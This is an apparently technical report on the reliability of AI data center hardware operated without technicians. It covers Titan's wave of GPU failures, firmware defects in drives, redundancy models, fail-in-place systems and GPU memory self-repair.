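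Correlated failures occur when a shared cause makes many parts fail together. AI clusters are prone to them because an operator typically buys thousands of identical servers within a few months. These servers have the same chip design and firmware, depend on the same air or coolant, often contain parts from the same production batches, and age together. Even an accurate failure rate from a cluster's first two years can therefore be a poor guide to the rate in its fourth year.

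### A defect that took years to appear

The best public record of such a wave comes from Titan, a supercomputer that Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran from 2012 to 2019. Titan had 18,688 NVIDIA K20X GPUs, one per server. The GPUs went through three rounds of rework, two on their mechanical assembly and one on their circuit boards.

Titan's first problem appeared before Oak Ridge had accepted the machine. HotHardware's *Solder Problems Trip Up Titan Supercomputer, Delay Final Certification* reports that Titan had to complete 95 percent of its jobs in a 14-day series of stress tests but completed only 92 to 93 percent. After several months of testing, engineers blamed the mixture of gold and tin in the motherboards' solder, which disrupted communication between the GPUs and the CPUs. This fault may have led to one of the rounds of mechanical rework.

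Titan then ran more reliably than projected. Tiwari, Gupta and colleagues (2015), in *Reliability Lessons Learned From GPU Experience With The Titan Supercomputer*, counted about one uncorrectable memory error every 160 hours between June 2013 and February 2015. That is 0.3 percent per GPU per year, similar to the rate at which the Delta supercomputer's staff replaced A100s. The errors did not come in bursts. Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues (2018), in *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan*, write that Titan had one failure every seven days instead of the projected one a day.

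GPU failures on Titan began to rise in July 2015. Memory errors stopped 58 jobs in 2015 and another 47 in the first two months of 2016. The scale of the problem became clear that April, and at the peak Titan lost an average of 12 servers a day. At that pace it would lose 23 percent of its servers in a year, about 80 times the early rate. The comparison is rough because the early figure counts memory errors and the later one counts lost servers.

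Engineers from Oak Ridge, NVIDIA and Cray, the company that built Titan, did not find the cause until late 2016. Wang, Oral and colleagues explain in *Learning from Five-year Resource-Utilization Data of Titan System* that the defect was in a resistor on the circuit board, not in the GPU chips. The resistor was not sulfur-resistant, and traces of sulfur are common in air. Sulfur reacted with silver in the resistor to form silver sulfide, which eventually broke the circuit. The GPU then failed permanently, and staff had to replace the whole module.

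An electrical current through the resistor was enough to cause this, even if the GPU was idle. Standby GPUs that were switched on would therefore have aged along with the busy ones.

Staff also had trouble telling failing GPUs from healthy ones. Even a healthy GPU has an uncorrectable memory error now and then, so staff removed a GPU only after several errors, by which time it might have crashed several jobs. Users adapted by running smaller jobs, or by reserving one or two spare servers and letting software retry after a failure. Among jobs on 10,000 servers or more, the share that used GPUs fell from 58.5 percent in 2015 to 41.6 percent in 2016, then rose to 77.9 percent in 2017.

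Titan's official statistics barely reflect the problem. In its assessment of its 2016 operations, Oak Ridge National Laboratory gives Titan's overall availability as 97 percent in both 2015 and 2016. The average time between interruptions of the whole system rose from 327 to 474 hours. These statistics can improve while thousands of GPUs are failing, because a dead GPU removes one server and leaves the rest of the machine running.

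### Why hotter GPUs failed sooner

Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues (2020), in *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, used survival analysis on more than 100,000 GPU-years of operation. This method estimates what share of the GPUs last to each age and accounts for those still working when the record ended. They found that a GPU's reliability depended heavily on how well it shed heat. Differences in lifetime closely followed the details of the cooling system and the way Titan assigned jobs.

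Each Titan cabinet held three stacked cages of servers, with air flowing through them. When Tiwari and colleagues took a snapshot of the temperatures, GPUs in the top cage were on average more than 10°F (about 6°C) hotter than those in the bottom cage. GPUs in the top cage also failed sooner.

Min, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data*, examined the same records in more detail, for 19,319 GPUs that Oak Ridge had installed before 2016. Of these, 3,093 failed with memory errors and 1,127 by losing their connection to the server, 22 percent in all. Lost connections and one large group of memory failures both clustered when the GPUs were around 3.5 years old. Cabinets where one kind of failure came early tended to have the other kind early too. GPUs near a wall had shorter lives than those near open space,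 probably because the wall trapped heat.

Their fitted curves show how far Titan was from a constant failure rate. They used a Weibull distribution, in which the failure rate at age $t$ is proportional to

$$t^{k-1}.$$

If $k = 1$, the rate is constant. For lost connections, the fitted $k$ is about 5, so the rate grows with the fourth power of age. By this fit, a four-year-old GPU was $2^4 = 16$ times as likely to fail in the next month as a two-year-old one in the same position.

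Even these figures may understate how many GPUs the defect would eventually have destroyed. Survival analysis normally assumes that units removed while still working were no more likely to fail than the units that stayed, but Oak Ridge removed the GPUs that seemed most likely to fail. Adjusting for each GPU's position corrects part of this bias, but probably not all of it.

### Replacing a GPU that NVIDIA no longer made

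NVIDIA stopped making the K20X before the failures peaked. Oak Ridge had added the shrinking supply of spare parts to its list of risks in January 2016, but by the time engineers fully understood the defect, too few spares were left to last for the rest of Titan's planned life. The usual forecasts of spare-part demand had not allowed for so many failures. NVIDIA and its partners eventually found or manufactured more modules without the defect. Staff had replaced about 8,500 GPUs by early 2017 and 9,500, just over half of Titan's total, by that July.

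There were not enough replacement GPUs for every server, so NVIDIA built a model to choose which GPUs to replace. It used each GPU's age, past failures, location and exposure to heat. Zimmer and colleagues report that at the peak it was over 90 percent accurate. This seems to be the share of failing GPUs that it had flagged beforehand, which doesn't measure how many sound GPUs it also flagged.

Buying more spares at the start would probably not have prevented the shortage. Oak Ridge's records include 631 more early GPUs than Titan had places for, so some of the first replacements presumably came from the original production. Spares from that production would have had the same resistor, so they would have been only a temporary fix, lasting perhaps about three years after installation.

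After the replacements, large jobs still failed more often than before, because the new GPUs were scattered among the old ones. In a simplified calculation, Zimmer and colleagues assume that the 9,500 new GPUs have one failure a day in total and the 9,188 old ones have five. A job on 4,000 servers then averages 57 hours between failures if all its GPUs are new, 18.5 hours if half are new, and 11 hours if none are.

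Moving thousands of GPUs to put the new ones side by side was impractical, so Oak Ridge changed the scheduling software. From July 2017, the scheduler assigned large jobs to servers with new GPUs first and gave more of the small jobs to servers with older ones. In simulations, large jobs got 33 percent more hours on reliable GPUs. This approach would work equally well without technicians, but it only changes which jobs are affected by the bad hardware.

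### Firmware counters and shared chips

A software bug can also make many parts fail at once. In November 2019 a supplier told HPE, a large server maker, that certain solid-state drives would fail after exactly 32,768 hours of operation, or about three years and nine months. A common type of 16-bit counter overflows at that number (2 to the 15th power), so the likely cause was a counter of operating hours. *HPE Advisory*, from the Irish government's cybersecurity agency, NCSC Ireland, warned that drives installed together might fail at about the same time and that their data would then be unreadable.

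Operators usually protect data by spreading it over several drives, so that the array survives the loss of one or two. HPE pointed out in its bulletin to customers that this does not help if more drives fail than the array can tolerate. Drives that started running on the same day would reach hour 32,768 of operation on the same day, however reliable they had been until then.

Operators could fix the defect by updating the firmware, without touching the drives, but they had to do so before the deadline. HPE told The Register (2019) that the supplier had reported the defect on November 15, and HPE was notifying customers ten days later.

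In February 2020 HPE learned of another defect, which would make some drives fail after 40,000 hours, or a little over four and a half years. Except in one product line, HPE expected no failures before October, which gave most customers eight months to update. HPE said that manufacturers across the industry had used these drives. In a later notice, HPE described a third, unrelated drive defect with a similar effect, which might also be present in other companies' products.

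When the defect is in a chip, a firmware update may not help. In 2017 Cisco, the network equipment maker, warned that a clock component in some of its routers, switches and security devices was likely to start failing after about 18 months of use. When the component failed, the device would stop working and could not restart. Cisco did not name the supplier, but around the same time Intel disclosed a matching defect in its Atom C2000 processors, which other companies used in servers and storage systems. An operator with equipment from several brands could have lost servers, switches and storage to the same chip.

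AI clusters have also had shared problems, including the backplane trouble in NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks and the early battery wear from power swings. But no operator of an AI cluster seems to have publicly reported a wave of permanent GPU failures like Titan's. Min, Wang and Chen (2026) still use Titan's records in *SSH-Net* and call them a popular dataset for studying GPU reliability. The oldest A100s are well past 3.5 years old, so the absence of reports is mildly reassuring about that generation. Large H100 clusters date from 2023 onward and are only now reaching that age, and the 72-GPU racks are younger still.

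### Why a second backup adds little

Reliability engineers often represent shared causes with the beta-factor model, which nuclear engineers developed in the 1970s. In this model, a share $b$ of each part's failure rate $m$ comes from causes that make all copies of the part fail at once, and the rest comes from causes that affect one copy at a time. All the copies therefore fail together at rate $bm$, no matter how many there are.

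Consider again the coolant loop that needs four pumps and has five, with $m = 0.1$ a year. If technicians replaced failed pumps within a day, independent failures alone would stop it about once in 1,800 years. With $b = 0.05$, the rate at which the loop fails becomes

$$bm + 5(1-b)m \times 4(1-b)m \times \frac{1}{365} \approx 0.005 + 0.0005 = 0.0055 \text{ a year,}$$

or once in about 180 years. The shared cause accounts for over 90 percent of this rate. A sixth pump would make the second term negligible but leave the first unchanged, so the mean time would rise only to about 200 years.

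| Pumps installed (four needed) | Mean time to losing the loop, with repairs within a day | Mean time with no repairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.6 years | 2.6 years |
| 5 | About 180 years | 4.7 years |
| 6 | About 200 years | 6.4 years |

Without repairs, the second spare helps more, because ordinary failures use up the pumps long before a shared cause is likely to occur. Independent failures stop the loops one by one, and some loops keep running for years. But if all the pumps in the building have the same faulty bearing, that defect could stop every loop at once. At a rate of 0.005 a year, the chance of this within five years is 2.5 percent.

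The value of $b$ is hard to know in advance. Engineers commonly assume it is between 1 and 10 percent, based on experience with similar equipment. An operator estimating it from Titan's first two years would have found almost no sign of a shared cause.

Titan also did not fit the model's assumptions. The resistor caused some of the GPUs to fail over more than a year, rather than all of them at once, and the failure rate rose steeply with age. The model fits the HPE drives better if an operator had switched them all on together, but even then the risk of failure was concentrated at a known age instead of being the same every year.

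### A wave at a site without technicians

Titan stayed useful because engineers could examine failed boards, get new ones and install thousands of them. Without replacements, Titan would have lost half its GPUs in about three years at the peak failure rate, compared with 1 percent at the early rate.

If Titan had kept 5 percent of its GPUs, or 934, as spares, they would have covered 17 years of failures at the early rate, but only 78 days at 12 failures a day. Any estimate of unattended running time that assumes a constant failure rate therefore leaves out one of the main ways a site could lose its capacity early.

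Software at an unattended site could slow the losses somewhat. It could run the GPUs at lower power to keep them cooler and assign important jobs to the ones least likely to fail. Switching off some GPUs might have preserved them for later, since current through the resistor was enough to trigger the fault. The papers on Titan report no test of this, and sulfur in the air would still have reached the resistors.

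An operator who planned for a long period without technicians could reduce the risk much more by buying parts from more than one manufacturer. If half the GPUs had come from another manufacturer, a faulty resistor would probably have affected only half of them. Mixing manufacturers is easiest for an operator that runs many separate copies of a finished model, since each copy can stay on one type of chip. It's harder for a single training job, which usually needs identical GPUs. Two brands may also contain the same part, as the HPE drives and the Cisco clock component show, so the operator would have to check who supplies the parts for each brand.

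Staggering the ages of parts also helps. If an operator had installed HPE's drives in four equal groups, six months apart, each group would have reached the deadline six months after the one before. When the first group failed, the operator would have lost a quarter of the drives and had warning about the rest. Many AI campuses open in phases, so their hardware already varies somewhat in age. Staggering doesn't help when a bad firmware update reaches every server on the same night or contaminated coolant reaches every rack. Operators can limit those risks by updating a few servers first and keeping the coolant loops separate.

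Other sites can also provide early warning, because a popular GPU will usually reach any given age somewhere else first. How much the warning helps depends on the defect. HPE's customers could save their drives by downloading an update, and an unattended site could have done the same if its software could receive and install it. With a defect like Titan's, the same site could copy data and move work to other GPUs in time, but the faulty boards would stay in their racks and keep failing.

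## Leaving failed parts in place and running on less

Operators can leave a dead part in place. In a fail-in-place design, software switches the part off and the equipment around it keeps working. The system degrades gracefully if its capacity falls only in proportion to what has failed.

Redundancy, like that of the coolant pumps, keeps a system at full capacity until the spares run out, and repair restores lost capacity. A fail-in-place system loses a little capacity with each failure and never regains it. Most operators who use this method also keep some equipment in reserve and send a technician when too much has failed.

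### What one dead GPU takes with it

How well this works depends mainly on the size of the fault domain. Suppose a cluster has 1,000 servers with eight GPUs each, and 500 of the 8,000 GPUs have died at random. If software can retire single GPUs, 7,500 remain, or 94 percent. If each dead GPU retires its whole server, a server stays in use only if all eight of its GPUs work. The probability of that is

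$$\left(1 - \frac{500}{8{,}000}\right)^8 \approx 0.60.$$

About 600 servers remain. The operator has lost some 3,200 GPUs, of which 2,700 still work.

The same calculation for other fault domains, again with one GPU in 16 dead, gives:

| What each dead GPU retires | Share of GPUs still in use |
|---|---|
| Only itself | 94% |
| A four-GPU tray | 77% |
| An eight-GPU server | 60% |
| A 72-GPU rack | 1% |

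If GPUs failed at 9 percent a year, the upper bound from the Llama 3 run, 500 of the 8,000 would have failed after nearly nine months. At 0.8 percent a year, the rate at which Delta's staff replaced H100s, it would take eight years.

Random placement is close to the worst case. If the dead GPUs were concentrated in a few servers, removing those servers would idle fewer working GPUs. In the extreme, 500 dead GPUs would fill 63 servers. But software can retire a single GPU only if the fault leaves the rest of the server running, which a coolant leak may not, and the job can use seven GPUs instead of eight.

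### Servers with dead memory modules and drives

*Hyrax* (Lyu, You and colleagues, 2023) describes a fail-in-place system for the ordinary CPU servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Azure normally takes a server out of service after any hardware fault until a technician repairs it. The median repair takes three days, and one in a hundred takes 190 days or more. About 2 percent of servers are waiting for repair at any time. Yet a typical server has at least 24 memory modules, six solid-state drives and six fans, and can run without one or two of each.

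Hyrax deactivates a dead part only if it is a memory module, a drive or a fan, the diagnostic software has identified its exact slot, and no more than two parts of that type would then be off. For a memory module, Hyrax changes a setting in the server's startup firmware so that the processor gives the module no addresses. For a drive, it disables the port and removes the drive from the list over which the server spreads its data. A dead fan only requires firmware that ignores the fan's error messages. The server must then pass the same tests as after a repair before it returns to service.

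Memory speed was the hard part. A processor spreads data across its memory channels so that it can read from all of them at once, and a missing module makes some of the remaining memory slower. In one configuration with a single module off, 38 percent of the memory still ran at the full 114 gigabytes per second, but half ran at 76 and the rest at 19. Hyrax maps the fast and slow regions and assigns the slow ones to small virtual machines (rented slices of a server), which have too few processor cores to use the full speed. Bandwidth then stayed within 1 percent of a healthy server's. Without this placement, average bandwidth was up to 36 percent lower, and the worst case was 82 percent lower.

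In simulations of 66 clusters over six years, Hyrax cut the number of repairs by 50 to 60 percent. Technicians replaced 75 percent fewer memory modules, half as many drives and 40 percent fewer fans. Part of the reduction came from combining jobs. When a server needed a visit, the technician fixed everything that had failed by then, and 56 percent of the remaining repair tickets covered more than one part. The real deployment was much smaller. It ran for a few months on some of Azure's clusters and covered a few types of parts.

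Hyrax still leaves 40 to 50 percent of the repairs to be done. A server has only one motherboard and usually one network adapter, so it can't keep running if either fails. Lyu and colleagues conclude that after six to ten years without any repairs, the lost capacity would cost more than most new data center designs save. Server repairs also take up only about half of technicians' hours at Azure, and Hyrax doesn't reduce the network, power and cooling work. It also helps little with defects shared by a whole class of parts. Azure had about a dozen suspected cases over three years, and Hyrax would have been an effective remedy for one.

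An AI cluster would gain less from Hyrax in its current form. Drives and ordinary memory caused only 5 of the 419 unplanned interruptions in the Llama 3 run. Salpekar and colleagues attribute 32 of the 678 interruptions in Meta's later run on 32,000 GPUs to these parts, and many of those 32 to a firmware bug. To save many repairs in such a cluster, the software would have to work around failed GPUs and GPU memory, as Hyrax does with cheaper parts.

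### Networks that route around dead links

When a link fails in a part of the network with parallel paths, software can calculate new routes and staff can leave the link in place. In *Fail-in-Place Network Design*, Domke, Hoefler and Matsuoka (2014) studied how long a supercomputer could run this way if staff replaced only critical parts. They simulated eight years of failures on two real machines, TSUBAME2.0 in Tokyo and the smaller Deimos in Dresden. TSUBAME2.0 had about 7,000 links and 500 switches, and about 1 percent of them failed each year, so nearly 8 percent would have failed by the end of the eight years.

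The choice of routing method affected network performance more than the failures did. A better method made TSUBAME2.0's network 2.1 times as fast even with every link working, and made it more tolerant of faults. The same method tripled throughput on Deimos, and eight years of accumulated failures caused no slowdown.

Other combinations of network layout and routing method did badly. Some routing methods take advantage of a network's regular layout, which makes them fast while everything works, but in one small simulated network, two dead links, 1 percent of the total, cut throughput by 30 percent. Methods that work on any layout cope better with failed parts but take longer to calculate routes, and they are slower on some regular networks. Domke and colleagues suggest changing the method as failures accumulate. Rerouting can take minutes, during which some servers can't reach each other.

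Their simulated faults never split the network. At the edge, where a GPU has no parallel path, a dead link still costs a GPU.

### Training jobs that shrink

*LiveR* (2026), a paper on resizing jobs while they run, reports that most production systems still have to restart a job to change its number of GPUs. Meta avoids this by splitting the cluster into groups. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025), about the software that connects Meta's GPUs, uses the term "shrink phase" for the period when a job runs with a group missing.

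Salpekar and colleagues tested this on 98,000 GPUs in 12 groups of 8,192. When they killed one group, the other 11 continued at the same speed per GPU, so the job lost a twelfth of its throughput. To rejoin, a repaired group copies the current model from healthy GPUs while they compute the next step. It contributes zeros to that step's corrections and ends the step with the same model as the other groups.

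The 80 percent share of useful time that they report comes from a calculation. In every 18 minutes between failures, the job runs for eight minutes with all 12 groups and seven minutes with 11, and stalls for three:

$$\frac{8 + 7 \times \frac{11}{12}}{18} \approx 80\%.$$

The stalls in the test totaled more than four minutes, before Meta had fixes for two of the delays. With stalls that long, the share would be a little over 70 percent, still far better than the 44 percent with full restarts.

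Shrinking doesn't seem to harm the finished model. In experiments on 256 GPUs, the researchers removed up to three groups for as long as 4,000 steps at a time. Accuracy fluctuated but ended up the same as in an undisturbed run. This is less certain for models hundreds of times larger.

The missing group can return only if it gets a replacement for its dead GPU. Without one, one dead GPU leaves 8,191 others idle, and a dozen permanent faults in different groups would end the job. The software could break up one group and use its 1,024 servers as spares for the rest. At the Llama 3 upper bound, a cluster of this size loses about 24 GPUs a day, so these spares would last six weeks if each fault retired a server. At Delta's rate, they would last about 16 months. When they ran out, the software would have to break up another group. Meta also keeps each group inside one building because connections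 between buildings are slower, so spares from another building would slow the group down.

A group can also keep running with fewer of its own GPUs. Training software often uses tensor parallelism, which splits each layer's arithmetic across GPUs connected by NVLink. The slices are normally equal, so one dead GPU stops all the GPUs sharing the layer. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (Arfeen, Gopireddy and colleagues, 2025) simulated a cluster of 32,000 GPUs that shared layers 64 ways. When 0.1 percent of the GPUs were dead, only 94 percent of the cluster was available. The formula for the eight-GPU servers gives the same result, since $0.999^{64} \approx 0.94$.

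One remedy is to divide the model's layers among however many GPUs still work. If two of 32 have died, the other 30 take slightly larger slices, and software gives their copy of the model seven training samples per step instead of eight so that it doesn't slow the other copies. Alternatively, the rack can give the surviving GPUs up to 30 percent more power so that they process all eight samples in the usual time. In simulations, dropping every copy of the model that contained a dead GPU reduced throughput by up to 12 percent. Giving those copies fewer samples lowered the loss to 3 percent, and giving them more power lowered it to under 1 percent. To keep the job at full size throughout, dropping copies required 90 spare groups of 32 GPUs, using fewer samples required 16, and using more power required none. In a prototype on two eight-GPU servers, the extra data shuffling slowed training by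 less than 1 percent.

These simulations assume that technicians repair dead GPUs within days, and the throughput results only cover clusters with up to 0.4 percent of their GPUs dead. Without repairs, a cluster would pass that level after 16 days at the upper bound of the Llama 3 failure rate, or after six months at Delta's rate. Extra power can make up for at most four missing GPUs in 32, and it heats the remaining ones. Higher temperatures shortened GPU lifetimes on Titan.

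Another system, ReCycle, gives the missing GPU's work to other GPUs while they would otherwise be idle. *ElasWave* (2025), which describes a competing system, sets the stricter goal that the job should proceed as if nothing had failed, down to using the same random numbers. Otherwise, engineers may struggle to tell whether an odd result comes from the model or from the missing hardware.

### Racks with eight GPUs in reserve

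In a 72-GPU rack, an operator can plan for jobs on 64 GPUs and keep eight in reserve. A model is also easier to divide across 64 GPUs than 72. The uptime guarantees that Nanos and colleagues described imply the same reserve, two trays out of 18. The reserve takes up 11 percent of the rack's capacity from the first day, although the spare GPUs can run small jobs until they are needed.

How long the reserve lasts depends on whether a dead GPU takes its tray with it. If it does, the third tray failure brings the rack below 64 GPUs. With a constant failure rate $r$ per GPU, this happens after an average of

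$$\frac{1}{4r}\left(\frac{1}{18} + \frac{1}{17} + \frac{1}{16}\right),$$

which is six months at the Llama 3 upper bound and five and a half years at Delta's rate. If software can retire GPUs one at a time, the rack stays at 64 or more until the ninth GPU dies. That takes about 18 months at the higher rate. At the lower rate the formula gives over 16 years, by which time wear would have made a constant rate unrealistic. In both cases the same eight GPUs last three times as long because the fault domain is smaller.

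### Serving a finished model on the GPUs that remain

An operator who serves a finished model can retire one copy at a time, but each copy may need all eight GPUs of a server. Standard serving software splits a model over one, two, four or eight GPUs. If one of the eight fails, the software falls back to four and leaves three working GPUs idle. If the model doesn't fit on four, the server stops.

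Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *FailSafe*, built a system that runs on seven, six or five GPUs. The difficulty is in the attention layers, which relate the words in a text to one another and consist of a small number of separate units called heads. With eight heads on seven GPUs, one GPU would get two heads and the other six would wait for it. FailSafe gives each GPU one head and puts a copy of the eighth on all seven, which take turns using it for different requests. *AnchorTP* (2025) describes a similar system that splits a model into slightly unequal pieces to fit any number of surviving GPUs.

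Xu and colleagues tested FailSafe by replaying a record of GPU availability from Google's cloud. They used one server with eight H100s to represent eight such servers. FailSafe delivered 95 percent of the throughput expected from the number of surviving GPUs with one model and 92 percent with a larger one. Standard software was 22 percent slower than FailSafe on the first model and 42 percent slower on the second. Recovery from a failure took 120 milliseconds instead of 22 seconds, because FailSafe keeps a backup of half-finished requests in the server's ordinary memory, so it doesn't have to recompute them.

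The largest models run on dozens of chips or more. *ReviveMoE* describes how Huawei handles failures in a mixture-of-experts model, which consists of many specialized subnetworks ("experts") and uses only a few for each word. When a chip stops sending its regular signal, the software moves that chip's requests to other chips, rebuilds the communication network without it and loads a version of the program prepared in advance for one fewer chip. Recovery took 10.2 seconds on 80 of Huawei's AI chips, compared with 83.1 seconds for a restart. Without that preparation, compiling the program for one fewer chip would have taken 12.9 minutes.

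If the dead chip held the only copy of some experts, the software can load them onto another chip or run without them. Loading them makes recovery much slower, but still 37 percent faster than a restart. In tests with DeepSeek V3, losing one expert in 32 lowered the average benchmark score only from 68.3 to about 68 percent. Losing the most-used half lowered it to 54 percent, and the score on math word problems fell from 64 to 11 percent. An unattended system that kept dropping experts could therefore go on answering requests at full speed while its answers got much worse.

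ReviveMoE handles the loss of one chip at a time, but not the failure of several servers or a chip that only slows down. Its design allows for the dead chip never returning to service, which an unattended site would also need.

### Why operators still repair

An idle GPU soon costs more than the labor to repair it. Suppose, for illustration, that a GPU earns \$2 an hour, a repair takes four hours of labor at \$50 an hour, and the warranty covers the part. If one dead GPU takes an eight-GPU server out of use, the operator loses \$384 a day, and the \$200 repair pays for itself in about half a day. If only the dead GPU is out of use, the loss is \$48 a day and the repair pays for itself in about four days. Fail-in-place software therefore makes the repair less urgent but still worthwhile.

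A dead tray also occupies a slot with power, cooling and network connections that a working tray could use. Jobs that need a fixed number of closely connected GPUs can't always use the GPUs that still work, even if there are enough in total.

Repair becomes less worthwhile as GPUs age. If newer models push the price of an old GPU down to 20 cents an hour, a dead one costs \$4.80 a day and its repair takes six weeks to pay off. An operator planning to replace the cluster soon might not bother. Scarce parts also discourage repair. Microsoft's *A fail-in-place approach for sustainable server operations* mentions that replacement components can be hard to obtain, and that repairs add to costs and carbon emissions as operators keep servers longer.

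Fail-in-place could also become attractive where servers are harder to reach, such as in sealed facilities. At Azure, server repairs make up 9 to 12 percent of the total cost of owning a server, and Hyrax would save about half of that. Lyu and colleagues estimate that this saving could pay for designs in which each repair takes about twice as long, as it may with some liquid cooling. If repairs took much longer than that, total costs would rise even with Hyrax.

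Operators could also repair servers less often. In the simulations with one round of repairs a year, Hyrax cut the median loss of computing time by 55 percent compared with switching off every faulty server until the next round.

### Cooling and power do not shrink the same way

Spare GPUs only postpone the need for technicians, and a fault in shared equipment can make the spares useless before they run out. When a coolant loop stops, the spare GPUs on it stop too, and software can't redirect the heat to another loop.

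At Delta's rate, 96 percent of GPUs would still work after five years without repairs. But at the illustrative rate of 0.1 failures per pump per year, only 35 percent of cooling loops with one spare pump would still be running at full load. If the two kinds of failure were independent, about 34 percent of the GPUs would both work and have cooling. If the pumps failed a fifth as often, the share would be 89 percent.

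Splitting the cooling into smaller loops of the same design would make the losses more gradual but would not reduce the average loss, because each loop would still stop when it had too few working pumps. Running the GPUs at lower power would help more. Neither measure would protect against a failure of the main switchgear or the outdoor cooling plant.

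## Hardware that repairs or reconfigures itself

Manufacturers often call hardware "self-healing" if it keeps working after a fault. The term covers four quite different things:

| What happens | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The chip corrects an error | Memory fixes a flipped bit | The data is right, but a weak cell may flip again |
| A spare takes over | A spare memory row replaces a bad one | Full capacity, with one spare fewer |
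| The chip isolates a bad region | The driver stops using a page of memory | Slightly less capacity |
| Damaged material restores itself | A capacitor regrows its insulating layer | The original part works again |

Data center hardware does very little repair in the ordinary sense of restoring damaged material. Many power supplies contain aluminum capacitors whose insulating oxide grows back over small defects, though this uses up some of the fluid inside. Transistors that have slowed down with use partly recover when their voltage is off. Manufacturers also call film capacitors self-healing, but these burn away the metal around a defect and lose a little capacitance each time. Cracked solder joints, worn pump bearings and dimmed lasers don't recover.

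Error correction, spares and isolation can still postpone a replacement for years. Most of the evidence on how well they work concerns GPU memory.

### How memory corrects a flipped bit

A small error-correcting code shows how check bits allow memory to correct one wrong bit and detect two. To store the four data bits 1, 0, 1, 1, it adds four check bits:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
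|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type | check | check | data | check | data | data | data | check |
| Bit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The check bits make the number of ones even in each of three overlapping groups. Group 1 contains positions 1, 3, 5 and 7; group 2 contains 2, 3, 6 and 7; and group 4 contains 4, 5, 6 and 7. The last check bit makes the number of ones in the whole row even.

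If the bit at position 6 flips to 0, groups 2 and 4 become odd while group 1 stays even. Adding the numbers of the odd groups gives 2 + 4 = 6, the position of the wrong bit, so the chip flips that bit back.

If position 3 flips as well, groups 1 and 4 are odd, which points to position 5, where nothing is wrong. But the whole row now has an even number of ones, and a single flip would have made it odd. The chip therefore detects that two bits are wrong but cannot locate them, so it reports an uncorrectable error. Three flips make the row odd again, so the chip may "correct" the wrong bit and pass on bad data without warning.

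Real memory uses longer codes, commonly with eight check bits for every 64 data bits. Correction fixes the data but not the cell that holds it. Crusoe, a cloud company, advises customers in its support page *Understanding GPU HBM Memory Health and Row Remapping* to watch single-bit errors, because they can be a sign that a cell will later cause an uncorrectable error.

### Spare rows, closed pages and contained errors

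After an uncorrectable memory error on an A100 or H100, the driver first ends the program that was using the bad data, so that the data can't spread (NVIDIA, 2022). This is called error containment, and other programs on the GPU keep running. The driver then marks the page of memory around the fault as unusable, which is called page offlining and doesn't require a reset.

The last step, row remapping, happens at the next GPU reset. The GPU permanently replaces the bad row with a spare, and the page becomes usable again. In the guide's example, a GPU has 640 memory banks. Each bank can replace eight rows, up to a limit of 512 for the whole GPU. Older GPUs had no spare rows and could only stop using bad pages, up to a limit of 64.

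Remapping fails if the GPU has already replaced eight rows in the affected bank or 512 rows in total, or if the fault is in a row that it has already replaced. Under NVIDIA's *RMA Policy*, customers can return a GPU after a failed remapping if NVIDIA's diagnostic tool confirms the failure.

Some Blackwell GPUs also have spare memory channels, which are separate data paths into the memory. NVIDIA's *RAS Repair* explains that after two remappings in one memory bank, another uncorrectable error there causes a GPU with a spare channel to switch to it at the next reboot. The GPU can replace a bad section of its cache in the same way.

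On certain GPUs of the H100 generation, "channel repair" instead means permanently switching off the faulty channel, which NVIDIA's diagnostic tool does by programming fuses on the chip. This isolates the fault rather than repairing it, though NVIDIA says the GPU then continues to operate normally. Older drivers run a security check that compares the chip with a record of what it should look like, and a GPU with a channel switched off failed this check until the operator updated the driver.

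### What these features achieved on Delta

Cui and colleagues found that H100s on the Delta supercomputer remained usable after 92 percent of uncorrectable memory errors. Remapping succeeded in 59 percent of cases. In another 33 percent, remapping failed, but containment worked and the driver took the bad page out of use. Containment failed in the remaining 8 percent, and the GPU needed a reset.

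The first version of the study gave a lower figure, for older GPUs. In it, Cui and colleagues reported that the recovery features lessened the effect of double-bit errors on applications 70.6 percent of the time. Both percentages are better read as how often the GPU stayed usable than as how often applications survived, because containment works by ending the affected program, and nearly every job on Delta that ran into a memory error failed.

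In one incident, a double-bit error on an H100 ended a job that had been running for almost 23 hours. The repair required no new part, but the server took 19 hours to return to service because it had to drain and reset before the GPU could replace the faulty memory row.

Recovery also depends on something triggering the reset. While staff were still testing Delta, one uncontained error persisted for 17 days because no monitoring system prompted them to reset the GPU. An unattended site could avoid this with fairly simple software.

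Eight of the 24 attempted remappings on the H100s failed. Cui and colleagues blame a shortage of spare rows, since the H100 has 2.4 times as much memory as the A100 but the same limit of 512 remappings. That's unlikely, because all 608 H100s together had only 24 uncorrectable errors in the period, so no GPU could have come near the limit unless it had already used most of its spares during testing. More likely, several faults hit the same bank, or a fault recurred in a row the GPU had already replaced.

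The replacement rates measured on Delta already reflect these features. Staff would presumably have replaced more than two H100s if the GPUs had no spare rows. An estimate of unattended running time based on Delta's rate therefore shouldn't lower that rate further to account for self-repairing memory.

These features also cover only part of the GPU. Delta's A100s had 77 errors in the connection to the circuit that controls the chip's power and clock speed, and 88 percent of those errors led to errors in the memory management unit. Cui and colleagues recommend duplicating such circuits, because the failure of one can disable the whole GPU.

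### Why spares delay failures and then bunch them together

At the steady rate of Delta's H100s, about 0.10 uncorrectable memory errors per GPU per year, using up 512 spare rows would take

$$\frac{512}{0.10} \approx 5{,}000 \text{ years.}$$

Faults spread evenly over the memory are therefore harmless. The danger is that a single weak bank will use up its eight spares while the rest of the memory is fine.

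Suppose a bank develops one new bad row a month on average, at random times. It can replace eight rows, so the ninth fault is the one that it can't handle. For a bank with $k$ spare rows and $r$ faults a month, the average time until remapping fails and the standard deviation of that time are

$$\frac{k+1}{r} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{\sqrt{k+1}}{r},$$

or nine months and three months here. A part with no spares and the same average life of nine months would have a standard deviation of nine months. Spares make the time of failure much more predictable, but they also concentrate the failures in a shorter period:

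| Months | Banks out of spares (eight spares, one fault a month) | Failed parts with no spares (same average life) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4% | 28% |
| 6 | 15% | 49% |
| 9 | 54% | 63% |
| 12 | 85% | 74% |

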